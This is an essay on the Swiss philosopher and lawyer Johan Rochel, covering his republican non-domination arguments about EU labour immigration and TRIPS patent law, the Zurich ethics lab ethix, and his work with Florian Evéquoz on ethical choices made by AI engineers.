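# Johan Rochel: Swiss philosopher and lawyer working on the ethics of innovation and AI

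## Training in philosophy and law, foraus and the ethics of migration

Johan Rochel (born 1983) is a Swiss philosopher of law who works on the ethics of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. He grew up in the canton of Valais. For about a decade he wrote mostly about migration, especially what a state owes to a foreigner who asks to enter. He then turned to international patent law, co-founded the Zurich innovation ethics lab ethix, and began to teach and write about robots and AI.

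In his CV, Rochel (2018) lists a master's thesis on self-determination as "non-domination", an article on the domination of migrants, and then papers on non-domination in intellectual property law and on the internet. Across these topics, he keeps asking who has power over whom, and whether the weaker party can hold the stronger one accountable for how it uses that power. He had spent ten years asking this about immigration offices, so he could ask it about the people who build software without changing his approach much.

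Rochel took a bachelor's degree in philosophy and political science at Lausanne and Zurich (2004-2007) and a master's in political and economic philosophy at Bern (2007-2009). He then took a second master's at Bern, in international and European law (2009-2011), and a doctorate in philosophy and law at Fribourg (2010-2014). Samantha Besson of Fribourg and Nicolas Levrat of Geneva supervised the doctorate.

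Rochel gave two reasons for his law degree to Thomas Gull of the University of Zurich, who reports them in *A Fairer World*. The lectures of the international lawyer Walter Kälin had convinced him that there was a great deal of philosophy in law. He also thought a lawyer has more sway over institutions than a philosopher does, because institutions are a matter of power and any policy that is to last must sooner or later become a binding text. This is doubtful as a general rule, since plenty of binding texts change very little, but it explains why, in nearly everything he wrote afterwards, he looks for a moral argument that a court or an office could use.

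He also worked in a centre for asylum seekers in 2009 and as a legal officer on asylum law at the Swiss Refugee Council in 2014.

### Freedom as non-domination

Rochel takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. For Pettit, a person is free when nobody can interfere with them without being made to take their interests into account. Pettit calls it domination when somebody has the power to interfere without this check, even if they never use it.

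Pettit holds that freedom requires more than being left alone. In his view, a tenant with no lease is not free, even if her landlord is pleasant, has never raised the rent and always knocks, because he could evict her tomorrow for any reason or none. She knows this, so she thinks twice before complaining about the boiler. If she had a lease and a rent tribunal to turn to, he could still evict her for not paying, but he would need a reason that somebody else could check.

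Honohan (2014), in *Domination and migration*, notes that the standard examples of dominated people are slaves and wives in patriarchal marriages. She adds that law can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as it is not arbitrary. Neo-republicans (unrelated to the US Republican Party), philosophers whose central value is non-domination, therefore tend to want a good deal of law.

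Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some say power is arbitrary when the people under it do not control it, others when no rules or procedures bind it, and others when it fails to serve the interests of those it affects. The political theorist Szilárd János Tóth, one of Rochel's critics, sorts the debate into these three views in *Republicanism and the legitimacy of state border controls* (2023), and reads Rochel as combining the first with the other two.

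### From discretion to domination

Rochel published his thesis in 2015 as *Immigration to the EU*. It examines economic immigration and family reunification under the common policy that the Lisbon Treaty made possible in 2009, and assesses that policy against the EU's stated founding values. In articles from 2017 onwards, he refines the argument, especially as it applies to labour migrants.

States claim almost complete discretion over people who apply from abroad to come and work. Other migrants have stronger legal protection. Before a state deports a resident for an offence, the European Court of Human Rights expects it to weigh the offence against the person's length of stay and family ties. EU citizens who move within the Union, and families who want to reunite, have rights that courts will defend. In *Working in tandem*, Rochel (2019) contrasts these cases with that of an Indian IT specialist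 who applies for a work permit from his home country. EU law sets conditions he must meet, but the authorities have wide latitude in judging whether he meets them, and a state may even refuse to process his application on the ground that it has admitted enough foreign workers.

"The End of Discretionary Immigration Policy?", which appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2021, explains why Rochel calls this domination and not simply a power that states should use more kindly. On Tóth's account of the argument, applicants put themselves at the mercy of the receiving bureaucracy. Superiors supervise the officials, and NGOs and political parties watch for breaches of the law, but none of these checks gives applicants any say in a decision that may settle where they live and work.

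Honohan had identified a similar problem five years earlier and wanted an international body to take over part of the decision. In *Working in tandem*, Rochel looks for a more modest approach that lawyers could use immediately.

Since Joseph Carens's article of 1987, philosophers had argued mainly about whether borders should be open or closed. Arash Abizadeh, with whom Rochel spent the spring of 2012 at McGill University in Montreal, then shifted the debate to who should decide. He argued that border controls coerce outsiders too, so outsiders have a claim to take part in making them. In *Towards a Legal Turn in the Ethics of Immigration*, Rochel (2017) argued that philosophers had neglected immigration law itself. To apply a legal principle such as equality, a judge has to assume something about what equality is for, and philosophers can help to make that assumption explicit and debate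 it. Rochel calls this a "normative reflexive dialogue". It depends on a legal order that already professes the right values, which is one reason why the EU suits his approach so well.

### A right to proper reasons

Rochel picks the principle of proportionality, which says that a public authority may interfere with people no more than it needs to for a legitimate aim. EU courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary, and sometimes also whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. Rochel wants to apply this test to a would-be immigrant's first application. This is difficult because the applicant is abroad, states decide on labour immigration largely by their own rules, and the applicant has no right to immigrate that a refusal could infringe.

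Rochel distinguishes between an applicant who is abroad and his application. The specialist in India is not under the EU's authority, but his application is, because an office will accept or reject it under EU rules. An asylum seeker whose boat a coastguard has stopped is in a different position, since the authority has power over the person. As for national rules, the EU's Single Permit Directive required member states to create a single procedure for work and residence permits but left the admission criteria to other laws. A state that runs this procedure is still carrying out EU law, so the general principles of EU law apply. Rochel builds on *Of General Principles and Trojan Horses* (online 2019), an article in which the legal scholar Jürgen Bast makes the related argument that some guarantees of fair procedure in immigration cases are fundamental rights.

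Rochel accepts that there is no right to immigrate. The law here protects the applicant's interest in fair handling, an interest the EU created when it opened the procedure.

The authority might turn the specialist down because too many people have already applied in his sector, citing only the articles and its right to protect the job market. EU law gives him a right to a reasoned decision, and Rochel uses proportionality to ask how good the reasons have to be. A refusal based on numbers fails if it doesn't include them, so the authority must first put its figures in the decision, such as the unemployment rate or the immigration statistics. At this stage nobody argues over whether they are the right figures. Later the applicant can ask why an unemployment rate of that size counts against him, and the authority has to explain how it interprets the figure. Rochel expects much of the gain to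 come from this second step, and only in the medium term, because an authority that has recorded its interpretation will find it awkward to interpret the same figure differently for the next applicant.

Rochel takes two arguments for giving the specialist reasons from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw. The first is that reasons are useful, because without them a person cannot defend himself and a court cannot review the decision. The second is that giving reasons shows respect for someone who can reason, and Mashaw calls authority without them "literally dehumanizing". Rochel doesn't choose between the two, since a refusal that states no facts is wrong under either.

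It is less clear how far the demand can go. When Estonia challenged a directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that lawmakers need not set out all the facts behind it, which are often numerous and complex. It is more reasonable to insist on facts for an individual refusal than for legislation, but the refusal in *Working in tandem* is hypothetical, and a court might well accept a sentence or two.

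Rochel also considers whether his construction needs proportionality at all, since one could simply ask for better reasons if those are the aim. He replies that anyone who wants to improve a right needs a standard to improve it by, and that courts already accept proportionality as a standard. He adds that proportionality brings the value of individual freedom into the procedure, and so serves as an "Ersatz" for the argument about a freedom to immigrate that the law does not yet recognise. He would prefer to argue about freedom directly, but uses proportionality as the closest argument that a judge will consider.

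Rochel himself points to a gap in this argument. If the EU has opened no legal channel for someone, that person can't lodge an application, and there is no procedure for the law to keep fair. So it seems that a state could escape all of these duties by closing the channel.

In *La fermeture des frontières est une impasse*, a July 2015 interview with the Swiss daily Le Temps, Rochel called for more legal ways to immigrate besides asylum. He also wanted asylum to cover more than political persecution, with environmental threats as one example. He complained of a "Zalando syndrome", named after the online clothes shop, in which governments treat migrants as parcels whose flow they must regulate and forget that they are people with plans. Borrowing from trade policy, he suggested that states could turn their obstacles to immigration into tariffs and then lower them over time. He said it would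 be better for the host country to receive the $20,000 that a migrant was paying smugglers, even if the employer ended up paying it.

That last clause is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. Tying a visa to a job already pushes immigrants into accepting exploitative conditions, as Tóth notes, drawing on the republican literature. An employer who has also paid $20,000 for a worker's entry has even more power over that worker. A neo-republican could be comfortable with the proposal only if it included some protection against this, such as a right to change jobs.

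### May a state not choose?

Many people will object that a country belongs to its citizens, who may choose whom to admit. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman gives the best-known liberal version of this objection. *Territorial Rights, Political Association, and Immigration* (2013) summarises him as deriving the right to control immigration from a freedom of association that the people of a state hold collectively. The usual comparison is with a golf club, whose members decide freely on new members. *Asylum and freedom of movement*, from the German university RPTU, uses this comparison and also presents the democratic reply that everyone whom a law coerces should have a say in it. In *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination*, Gadomski attacks the related argument from self-determination. He takes self-determination to be a claim against hierarchy between groups, so it justifies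 exclusion only where immigration threatens real oppression, which it rarely does for rich and powerful states.

Rochel replies in *Working in tandem* that philosophers have attacked the state's competence directly for thirty years, and that he would rather constrain it. He would let the state choose whom to admit but hold it to the principles it has already accepted. I think this answers the golf club analogy. A club that has published its conditions and invited applications has a duty to assess each application honestly against those conditions, even if it was free to set different ones.

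It does not work so well for the larger claim that discretionary immigration policy should end because it dominates people. Pettit's view counts against this claim, since he holds that border controls in themselves dominate nobody. Tóth agrees with Rochel that they do, but objects that the ideal of non-domination also protects the citizens of the receiving country. If freedom means control over one's own fate, then a people that loses control over who settles among it also loses some freedom, and we cannot determine from non-domination alone whose loss matters more.

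Rochel concedes that the ideal supports arguments on both sides. He answers that helping people in need justifies the loss to the receiving society, and he points out that western Europe has taken in large numbers of migrants for more than six decades without any of its countries becoming an autocracy. Tóth replies that those countries never opened their borders, so they may have avoided autocracy because of the controls that Rochel criticises. He also cites research in which mass immigration erodes trust and social cohesion, though he acknowledges that these findings are not definitive.

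I think Tóth has the stronger argument, but it damages Rochel's position less than one might expect. Tóth finds non-domination ambiguous except on two points: it clearly requires states to admit refugees, and it clearly gives all migrants a right to contest decisions about their own admission. Nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so the programme of *Working in tandem* remains almost intact. The objection does cast doubt on the more ambitious idea that non-domination alone could determine how much control over immigration a state should give up.

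### foraus, the workshops and the books

Much of Rochel's work on migration took place outside the university, at foraus (Forum Aussenpolitik), a Swiss foreign-policy think tank that relies largely on volunteers. Rochel lists himself as a researcher there from 2009 and as vice-president from 2011 to 2017, when foraus had more than 1,000 members, a team of 12 and a budget of over a million francs. foraus' *Johan Rochel* describes him as a contributor and a member of its review board, while the Max Planck Institute's *Dr. Stefan Schlegel, 2016-2018* calls Schlegel, his occasional co-author, a co-founder.

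His discussion papers there, most of them written with colleagues, are 20 to 50 pages long. Some addressed proposals for a national vote, including a 2010 paper on the popular initiative to deport foreigners who commit crimes and a 2012 paper on an initiative to put more international treaties to a popular vote. Others defended the European Convention on Human Rights (2010), proposed human rights as the basis of foreign economic policy (2013) and argued for a flexible association with the EU (2016).

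In 2015 Rochel founded the Atelier d'éthique de la migration, which ran workshops for officials, politicians and the public. With a team of three and a budget of over 200,000 francs, it held more than 100 workshops in three languages. The count is his own, and he gives no measure of what participants did differently afterwards. That measure would be the most useful one to have, because he took up law in order to have more effect.

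Rochel's books from these years are aimed at the same public. *La Suisse et l'Autre* (2015) is a plea for a liberal Switzerland, and *Migrationsland Schweiz* (2016), which he edited with Christine Abbt, collects 15 ideas for the country's future. *Repenser l'immigration: une boussole éthique* ("Rethinking immigration: an ethical compass") came out in October 2016 and in 2017 won the Trophée de l'enseignement en éthique, a Paris prize for the teaching of ethics. That year he also gave a talk at the Graduate Institute in Geneva on how one could justify protecting intellectual property.

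## From patent law to ethix, a lab for innovation ethics

The Geneva talk was part of Rochel's new project, a habilitation on TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents, copyright and other intellectual property. A habilitation is the second major thesis that qualifies a scholar in German-speaking countries to teach independently at a university. According to foraus, he was at the University of Tokyo and the Swiss Institute in Rome in 2017-2018. In January 2018 he co-founded ethix, a Zurich "lab for innovation ethics" that advises companies. Within about a year, his focus had moved from the ethics of immigration to who may use inventions, and then to how people should design them.

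### Reading TRIPS against its own aims

TRIPS sets minimum standards that WTO members must put into their own law. Patents have to last at least twenty years and cover every field of technology, including medicines. India granted no patents on drugs themselves until 2005, so its manufacturers could copy medicines patented elsewhere. *TRIPS and the Tradification of Intellectual Property* (2025) recounts how the agreement of 15 April 1994 brought intellectual property law and trade law closer together. A country that breaks the patent rules can now face trade sanctions, and countries that wanted the benefits of WTO membership had to accept TRIPS.

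Rochel told Gull that the TRIPS agreement mirrors the imbalance of power between industrialised and developing countries, and that it gives rich countries and companies too much power at the public's expense. In *Intellectual property and its foundations*, Rochel (2020) separates critics' complaint that TRIPS favours developed countries over developing ones from their complaint that it favours private interests over public ones. The second complaint also applies within rich countries, since a Swiss health insurer pays the patent holder's price too.

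He proposes a new interpretation of TRIPS rather than a new treaty. National officials can adopt an interpretation when drafting a patent law, as can a WTO panel when deciding a dispute, and it needs no ratification. A new treaty would be harder to achieve because the WTO works by consensus, so the countries that gain from the present rules can block new ones. Members agreed on the first amendment to TRIPS, a narrow one about exporting generic medicines, in 2005, and it took until 2017 for enough of them to ratify it.

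Rochel draws on Articles 7 and 8 of the TRIPS Agreement. Article 7 says that intellectual property protection should contribute to innovation and the spread of technology, to the advantage of both producers and users and in a way that serves social and economic welfare. Article 8 lets members take measures to protect public health and nutrition, provided these are consistent with the rest of the agreement. Rochel thinks an interpreter has to balance the treaty's competing aims when reading these two articles, and then use them as a guide to the articles that follow. In his view, they specify what kind of competition in world trade the treaty is meant to support and why intellectual property should be protected at all.

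The justification for patents can greatly affect how patent law is interpreted. One example, which is not Rochel's, is the compulsory licence, which lets a government authorise someone else to make a patented product. TRIPS permits such licences but entitles the patent holder to "adequate" remuneration. If a patent is simply the owner's property, an adequate payment might be close to the market price. If states grant patents to spread technology and raise welfare, "adequate" can hardly mean a payment so high that the licence becomes useless.

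Rochel illustrates this with the *Plain Packaging* dispute. Australia had made tobacco companies sell cigarettes in drab packs without logos, and several countries complained that this encumbered trademarks "unjustifiably", which TRIPS forbids. In 2018 the WTO panel drew on Articles 7 and 8 to decide what could justify such a burden, accepted public health as a reason, and found for Australia. This shows that the two articles can influence a ruling. It was a fairly easy case, though, because hardly anyone disputes that smoking kills. With a patented medicine, both sides can appeal to health, since the company will argue that the medicine wouldn't exist without the patent.

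Another difficulty is that TRIPS sets only a minimum level of protection. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2018), in *From TRIPS to FTAs and Back*, points out that most bilateral and regional treaties on intellectual property require significantly more protection than TRIPS. A generous reading of TRIPS will do little for a country that has already given up its flexibility in a trade deal with a richer partner.

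As with immigration offices, Rochel lets the stronger party keep its powers but holds it to principles it has already agreed to. The weaker party is now usually a state. This makes domination harder to prove, because a state consented to TRIPS, whereas the Indian IT specialist never consented to EU immigration law. But consent means less when the alternative is to stay outside the world trading system.

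Rochel contacted the WTO, the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization about the project. When Gull asked him about power, he answered that "power is based on ideas" and that people can only consider ideas that have been put forward. This seems at odds with his reason for studying law, that ideas alone have too little influence on institutions. Negotiators in Geneva have already been hearing arguments for fairer patent rules for decades.

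Rochel's habilitation succeeded, and the University of Zurich lists him as a Privatdozent, a scholar with the right to teach but no chair, for international law and legal philosophy. Cambridge University Press announced the resulting book for September 2026, with free online access. In *TRIPS Foundations Revisited*, Rochel (2026) again defines freedom as protection against domination, and presents TRIPS as the agreement that structures the whole international regime, not as a technical trade instrument. One chapter describes TRIPS as the "normative anchor" of that regime, which looks like his answer to the problem of the stricter bilateral treaties. He also argues that TRIPS can offer weaker trading partners some consistency and foreseeability during trade conflicts. This view is kinder to the agreement than one might expect from a critic, but it is plausible, since a small country usually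 does better under a flawed common rule than in a negotiation with a large one.

The book adds a second principle, sufficiency, to non-domination, and its third chapter gives a "republican-sufficientarian" account of Articles 7 and 8. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, whether or not they have equal shares. Hans Morten Haugen's endorsement of the book describes this as a concern with basic needs. The addition makes sense because non-domination is a reason to deny patent holders unchecked power over patients, but it doesn't determine how much medicine patients are owed. Peter Drahos, whom Rochel had cited in 2020 on how TRIPS was imposed on developing countries, also endorses the book and calls it "profoundly important". Publishers choose their endorsements, so these two show only that Rochel has persuaded some people who know the field.

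### The lab and its money

Innovation ethics, as Rochel practises it, covers the value choices people make when they design, finance, protect and use new technologies, so it can begin much earlier than patent law, which applies once somebody has an invention to protect. His co-founder at ethix, Jean-Daniel Strub, is a theologian by training who had run the office of Switzerland's national ethics commission for human medicine and sat in Zurich's city parliament. Lea Strohm, who had studied the use of AI in medical imaging, joined as lab manager and was joint managing director by 2021. AMLD's *Lea Strohm* lists start-ups, larger companies, incubators and government among those ethix works with.

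Ethix's start-up money came from the Migros Pioneer Fund, which is financed by subsidiaries of the Swiss retailer Migros. Migros' *ethix* describes a plan to develop tools for start-ups to assess the ethics of their products, and to run public events. The fund supported ethix from 2018 to 2021. The fund's head told the journalist Benita Vogel that projects receive between several hundred thousand and several million francs, over three and a half years on average.

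That support had just ended when Vogel interviewed Rochel in September 2021 for *Von null auf hundert*. Rochel said ethix now had to prove it could balance public engagement, such as panel discussions, with commercially successful consulting.

### Cubera and the smart camera

In a talk at the engineering school in Rapperswil on 6 November 2019, Rochel showed how he would approach a company. His slides, *Innovationsethik* (Rochel, 2019), begin with Cubera, a start-up whose core business is a smart camera with AI software that records and processes video. The founders wanted to explore good uses of the technology and to show that face recognition need not lead to a dystopia. Rochel asked how Cubera could identify the risks of its technology and how it could deal with them, for instance by changing its internal processes. He warned against "technology hype", in which a company builds something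 because it can.

For the first question he listed six areas of risk. Suppose a supermarket buys the camera to spot known shoplifters. One risk is opacity, because customers may not realise that the camera compares their faces with a list. Another is privacy, because they have no control over what happens to the images. A third is misuse, since a manager could use the system to time the staff's breaks. A fourth is a gap in responsibility. If the system takes an innocent customer for a thief, the shop can blame the software and Cubera can blame the shop's settings. The other two, the contribution to a surveillance society and harm to society in general, are barely noticeable in a single supermarket. They appear when a thousand shops have the camera, and they can't be attributed to any single sale.

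Rochel then divided the ethical work into three circles. The first is the technology, which the ethicist discusses in the lab with designers, engineers and founders. The second is justice and society. Cubera has to ask what its customers want the camera for and whether it should work with certain companies or states, and the slide names China. The third is what Rochel calls "narratives", the basic ideas through which people understand their lives. He asked the audience whether they would behave differently if someone were filming them. Most people would, even if nobody ever watched the film.

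The second circle probably matters most for a company like this. If engineers make the software more accurate and the storage more secure, a police force that wants to identify demonstrators will have a better tool for doing so.

Rochel offered companies ethical risk assessments, exercises to identify their values, and training for managers and staff. He also offered two newer formats, a permanent contact point for ethical questions and an "ethicist in residence". These offers were for companies in general, and he did not report an outcome for Cubera. A risk assessment would answer the founders' first question. The newer formats seem better suited to the second, which needs someone who is still available when a questionable customer wants to place a large order.

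The slides don't include an option to drop face recognition altogether. The founders had set out to show that the technology can be harmless, and an adviser who accepts that aim has already conceded a lot. The people being filmed have the most to lose, but they get no say in any of the formats. Rochel had criticised immigration offices for the same thing.

His colleague Strohm came closer to that point in a Migros interview, *Why algorithms should be accompanied by a package insert* (2021). She gave the example of software that German migration offices used to judge where asylum seekers came from by recordings of their voices. The software might give a 67.82 percent probability of eastern Syria, and a clerk would take the decimals for exact science. She suggested showing "high", "medium" or "low" instead. This is easy to do and would remove the false precision, but a clerk may trust the word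 "high" just as blindly, and the labels hide how close a case was to a cutoff. She went further by also demanding that people be able to have such a decision explained to them and to contest it, which is close to what Rochel had asked for on behalf of the IT specialist.

### Does the client pay for decoration?

Critics of corporate ethics programmes use the term "ethics washing" for a company buying advice to look responsible and then carrying on as before. Ethix could face this criticism because the client pays, decides what the ethicist gets to see, and can ignore the result. Rochel's slides list a better reputation and easier fundraising among the benefits of innovation ethics, and a company can gain both without changing its product.

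Rochel gave a reply in 2024, when he was teaching at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. In EPFL's *I want to give students a toolbox for identifying ethical issues*, he says that "we don't bring ethics into AI systems", because it is already there in designers' choices and trade-offs, and the task is to make it explicit. If so, the adviser's work is part of making the product, not decoration. Strohm's interview supplies a more practical defence. She said that the law did not require companies to check the quality of their algorithms, and that many did not check because of the time and expense. Without paid advisers, such companies might get no advice at all.

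Both replies are good, but neither removes the conflict of interest. An adviser can make a trade-off explicit and still hesitate to tell a paying client to give up its main product. Rochel's remark about the splits suggests he saw this tension, at least as a matter of budget. Once the Migros money was gone, the lab depended on its consulting, which gave clients influence over it whether they wanted it or not. The lab could best answer the charge by publishing a list of products that clients changed or abandoned on its advice, though confidentiality makes this unlikely.

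Ethix continued after its grant ended. NEK-CNE's *Lebenslauf*, Strub's CV for the national ethics commission, lists him as co-managing director on 1 January 2026. He also headed an institute at a Zurich health foundation, managed a health network and co-chaired the canton's Social Democrats, so ethix can hardly have been a full-time job for him. Spital Zollikerberg's *Dr. Jean-Daniel Strub* lists innovation ethics and digital ethics as his field there. The Geneva foundation GESDA, which tries to anticipate scientific breakthroughs so that diplomats and the public can prepare for them, calls Rochel a co-founder of ethix and mentions no management role.

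Rochel wrote "The Ethics of Anticipation" for GESDA in 2023, and GESDA's *Science Anticipation* still lists it among the foundation's explainers. GESDA's *The Value of Science Anticipation* describes anticipation as treating the future "as a range of possibilities" to decide what to do now. The ethical work therefore starts before there is a start-up to advise or a client to pay for the advice.

### A "diluted" subject

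Ramsauer (2021) made a different complaint in *Johan Rochel, the far-center string-puller*, a portrait for the Swiss magazine Le Regard Libre. She counted at least thirteen roles he held and wrote that a philosopher's object of research is vast, "and diluted". His broadcast appearances partly support her view. Avis d'expert‧e‧s' *Johan Robert Rochel* lists six between January 2020 and November 2025. Three are about robots, but one is about whether people should still celebrate the first of May and another about whether religion should be a compulsory school subject.

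His work on migration, patents and software shares a question about unequal power, but one can ask that question about almost anything, so it doesn't by itself make the work deep. Better evidence that his thinking isn't diluted is that he learned the law in detail in two of these fields and wrote a thesis on each, and that he wrote a 320-page book on the foundations of TRIPS. Ramsauer was writing five years before the book's announced publication. Her doubt has more force for AI, where he has no work of that size and his main contribution so far is a paper on the choices AI engineers make.

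## Ethical choices in building AI systems and robots

Rochel's central claim about AI is that its designers already make ethical choices and should make them explicit. The claim goes back to his work with Florian Evéquoz of the HES-SO University of Applied Sciences in Sierre, in Rochel's home canton. In *Getting into the engine room*, Rochel and Evéquoz (2020) look for value choices in work that sounds purely technical, such as filling in missing data in a table.

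They count a question as ethical if it concerns the reasons somebody should be able to give for a decision. This definition is wide enough to cover the choice of a file name. They narrow it a little by asking only that engineers be able to justify any decision, without actually having to justify them all. An engineer still needs to know which decisions deserve careful thought. The paper is most useful on this point, because it goes through an ordinary project and picks out the choices that are easy to miss.

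Rochel and Evéquoz use "AI engineer" to mean anyone who prepares the data for a system, chooses its algorithms or tunes it. This person usually works for a company or a public body, where a project leader sets the objective. Rochel and Evéquoz follow CRISP-DM, a standard template for data projects, and concentrate on three stages: preparing the data, choosing and configuring the model, and evaluating and tuning the result.

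### Preparing the data

Suppose a bank wants software to assess loan applications, but its records lack an income for many recent immigrants. The engineer can estimate the missing incomes from those of similar customers, which assumes that the immigrants earn the same. She can also drop income from the model, but then it ignores something that matters for every applicant's loan. Rochel and Evéquoz recommend that engineers document how they handle missing data. They also want engineers to understand the project's purpose, because a fix that only gets the software running may not represent people fairly.

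They argue that feeding the algorithm all the data and letting it find what matters is also a decision, and that she owes her team and the public a reason for trusting it to separate the relevant data from the rest.

Bias is a harder problem because an engineer can find statistical differences between groups in almost any data, but she needs a standard to decide which of them are objectionable. Rochel and Evéquoz use the example of car insurance. Men and women have different accident records, so an insurer can predict costs better by including gender. The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums. The statistics were accurate, so cleaning the data would not have shown that the insurer had to ignore them. Rochel and Evéquoz therefore ask the engineer to state her standard and to take it from values her society already accepts, such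 as those in its constitution.

### Choosing a model, with a spam filter as the example

Rochel and Evéquoz argue that when engineers say they simply choose the most efficient algorithm, as they often do, "efficient" means little until somebody says which resource counts. The fastest algorithm may not be the one that uses the least energy. A model may also predict very well but produce results that nobody can explain. Rochel and Evéquoz recommend that engineers say what kind of performance they want, list the drawbacks of the tool they choose and address the trade-offs openly.

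They mention spam detection as a case where one kind of mistake matters more than the other. In an invented example, a company might test two filters on 1,000 emails, 200 of them spam.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam let through (of 200) | 10 | 48 |
| Genuine emails blocked (of 800) | 40 | 2 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The filters are equally accurate, meaning that they sort the same share of emails correctly. But A blocks one genuine email in 20, and B blocks one in 400. People who use B have more junk to delete, but they are less likely to miss a genuine email such as a job offer.

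Suppose that blocking a genuine email is *w* times as bad as letting one spam email through. The total harm from A is then 10 + 40*w*, and from B it is 48 + 2*w*. These are equal when *w* is 1, and B is better for any higher value. If *w* is 20, the harm is 810 for A and 88 for B. An engineer who goes by accuracy alone has set *w* at 1, probably without noticing. Rochel and Evéquoz would set it higher, as most people would. A firm whose staff keep falling for fraudulent emails might set it below 1 and choose A.

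Engineers also compare models by the "area under the curve", which summarises how well a model ranks spam above genuine mail across all possible cutoffs. Rochel and Evéquoz describe it as giving both kinds of mistake the same weight, which isn't quite right, because the area doesn't determine where the cutoff should be. A and B could even be one model with two different cutoffs, and they would then have the same area. This strengthens Rochel and Evéquoz's argument, since an engineer could report an excellent score without having chosen a cutoff, the choice that users will notice most.

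### Evaluating and tuning

The engineer has to interpret the first results. She may mistake a coincidence for a meaningful pattern, or tune the model so closely to her data that it learns little beyond the quirks of that data. Both errors are more likely under time pressure. If the results disappoint, she can change the algorithm, its settings or the data, but each change raises the questions from the earlier stages again.

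Rochel and Evéquoz mainly recommend that the engineer set up a regular discussion of the system's limitations with the project leader, well before the project ends. They add that her responsibility grows with her knowledge of how others will use her work. She has a stronger duty to warn if the software will decide about people automatically than if a professional will only consult it. That distinction may be too generous, since the clerks in Strohm's example would take a percentage for exact science. Tying responsibility to knowledge also seems to reward an engineer who avoids asking what the system is for. Rochel and Evéquoz partly prevent this by telling her to find out the objectives, and the reasons for them, at the start.

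### Engineers with power and engineers under it

Rochel and Evéquoz justify these recommendations with non-domination, the idea that nobody should have power over others without being made to take their interests into account. They claim only that the theory is fruitful, not that it is the best one for the purpose. An engineer has this kind of power over a project leader who can't check her work. Through the project leader, she also has it over the people the system will affect, most of whom she will never meet. A tight deadline and the lack of a meeting at which to raise her doubts are enough for domination to occur, even if she intends no harm.

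An engineer's employer has power over her too, and may make her work on a project she thinks is wrong. Rochel and Evéquoz therefore want a professional code that both restrains and protects engineers. They compare engineers with doctors, who can threaten their patients' freedom but whose own freedom a hospital can threaten. They suggest that the code could include measures proposed by the engineers' association IEEE: independent review, technical documentation and processes that outsiders can audit. They also favour more diverse teams, because people with similar backgrounds rarely have to spell out their assumptions to one another.

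The comparison with doctors is a good one, but a doctor who refuses an order can point to a licence and to a professional body that might revoke it. Most AI engineers have neither, and their employer can give the job to somebody less scrupulous. A code without such backing depends on the employer's goodwill, and Pettit holds that goodwill is not enough to make anyone free.

The engine-room paper gives even less to the people affected by the system. The engineer must be able to justify her choices to colleagues and to the public, but a rejected loan applicant has no right to see her notes. In his work on migration, Rochel wanted the Indian IT specialist to be given reasons he could challenge. The paper's version of non-domination is weaker because it relies on powerful people to be conscientious and gives those under them little means of insisting on it.

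### Objectives, and models that somebody else trained

Rochel and Evéquoz assume that the data was collected and stored legitimately. They also assume that the client and the objective are legitimate, after briefly asking what an engineer should do if the mafia orders a data-mining project. Their analysis ends when the engineers release the product, so they don't discuss its effects on jobs or social policy.

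The last assumption excludes questions about a system's purpose. Journal du Net's *L'IA manque de philosophie* (2026) criticises companies for auditing AI only after they have fixed its objectives, and argues that philosophy should come in before a particular idea of work or performance is built into a system. If a warehouse ordered software to rank its staff by parcels per hour, the engineers could follow every recommendation in the paper and still produce a well-documented, unbiased ranking by a bad standard. Rochel knew this, since he had included customers' purposes among the things an ethicist should examine when he gave his Cubera talk in 2019.

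The three stages also fit less well now than they did in 2020. Rochel and Evéquoz described engineers who built a system for a specific task, but many organisations now adapt a general-purpose model that someone else has trained. For example, EPFL reports that the canton of Ticino is introducing an in-house translation system that uses the Swiss model Apertus, to keep sensitive documents and the technology itself under the canton's control. EPFL and ETH Zurich released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025.

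Suppose the system has to translate *Pflegefachperson*, a gender-neutral German word for a nurse, into Italian, where the usual words are *infermiere* for a man and *infermiera* for a woman. The texts used to train Apertus will strongly influence which word appears, and the canton's engineers didn't choose those texts. They can still test how the system translates such words and correct it. They also choose the model, but for most of the data they rely on what the developers disclose. Apertus's developers disclose an unusual amount, whereas an engineer who adapts a closed commercial model may learn very little about its data.

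The paper's advice would therefore need to include a duty for developers to explain their choices to everyone who builds on their model. The EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2025, requiring makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that integrate them. Unlike the professional code, this duty is legally binding.

### Teaching at EPFL

Rochel was already teaching engineers before he wrote the paper. In his September 2018 CV, he lists himself as a lecturer in "Ethics of Robots" at EPFL. According to an EPFL course summary, students learn to define a robot and to identify the ethical and legal questions it raises.

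In autumn 2023 Rochel began teaching a master's course on the ethics and law of AI, which he had developed with a student, Baptiste Lecoeur, in what EPFL calls a "teacher-student tandem". More than 80 students from at least five master's programmes enrolled. For 45 minutes a week they applied the ethical frameworks from the lectures to real cases. Rochel had to put a time limit on the discussions, and he told EPFL that students could argue for hours about how to control autonomous weapons.

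Rochel tells his students, "I'm just going to help you do what you do better." This is a clever way to win over engineers who expect a philosopher to lecture them. But it could also suggest that ethics always improves a project, when sometimes the right decision is to refuse the project.

Four videos, each about eight minutes long, followed in March 2024. Rochel made them with the illustrator and teaching assistant Adrien Miqueu and modelled them on popular science channels on YouTube. He intended them for students and for people who buy AI for their companies. He also wanted to preserve teaching material. EPFL offers about 150 courses in the humanities and social sciences, and when a teacher leaves, the material is lost. Rochel imagines a "Netflix of humanities" that would keep some of it.

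Rochel says that students who choose such a course are already motivated, and that the challenge is reaching the others. A compulsory course would reach all of them, not just the few who might watch short, funny videos. The early feedback he reports is enthusiastic, but it can't show whether graduates will speak up when a project leader is in a hurry.

His approach has become fairly common in engineering schools. Télécom Paris' *Teaching engineers to understand ethical and regulatory constraints, and propose solutions* describes courses in which students learn that design choices create trade-offs, for instance between fairness and accuracy, and that they must discuss each one and document the decision. This advice is nearly the same as the engine-room paper's, but without the theory of freedom, which suggests that engineers can use it without accepting the theory.

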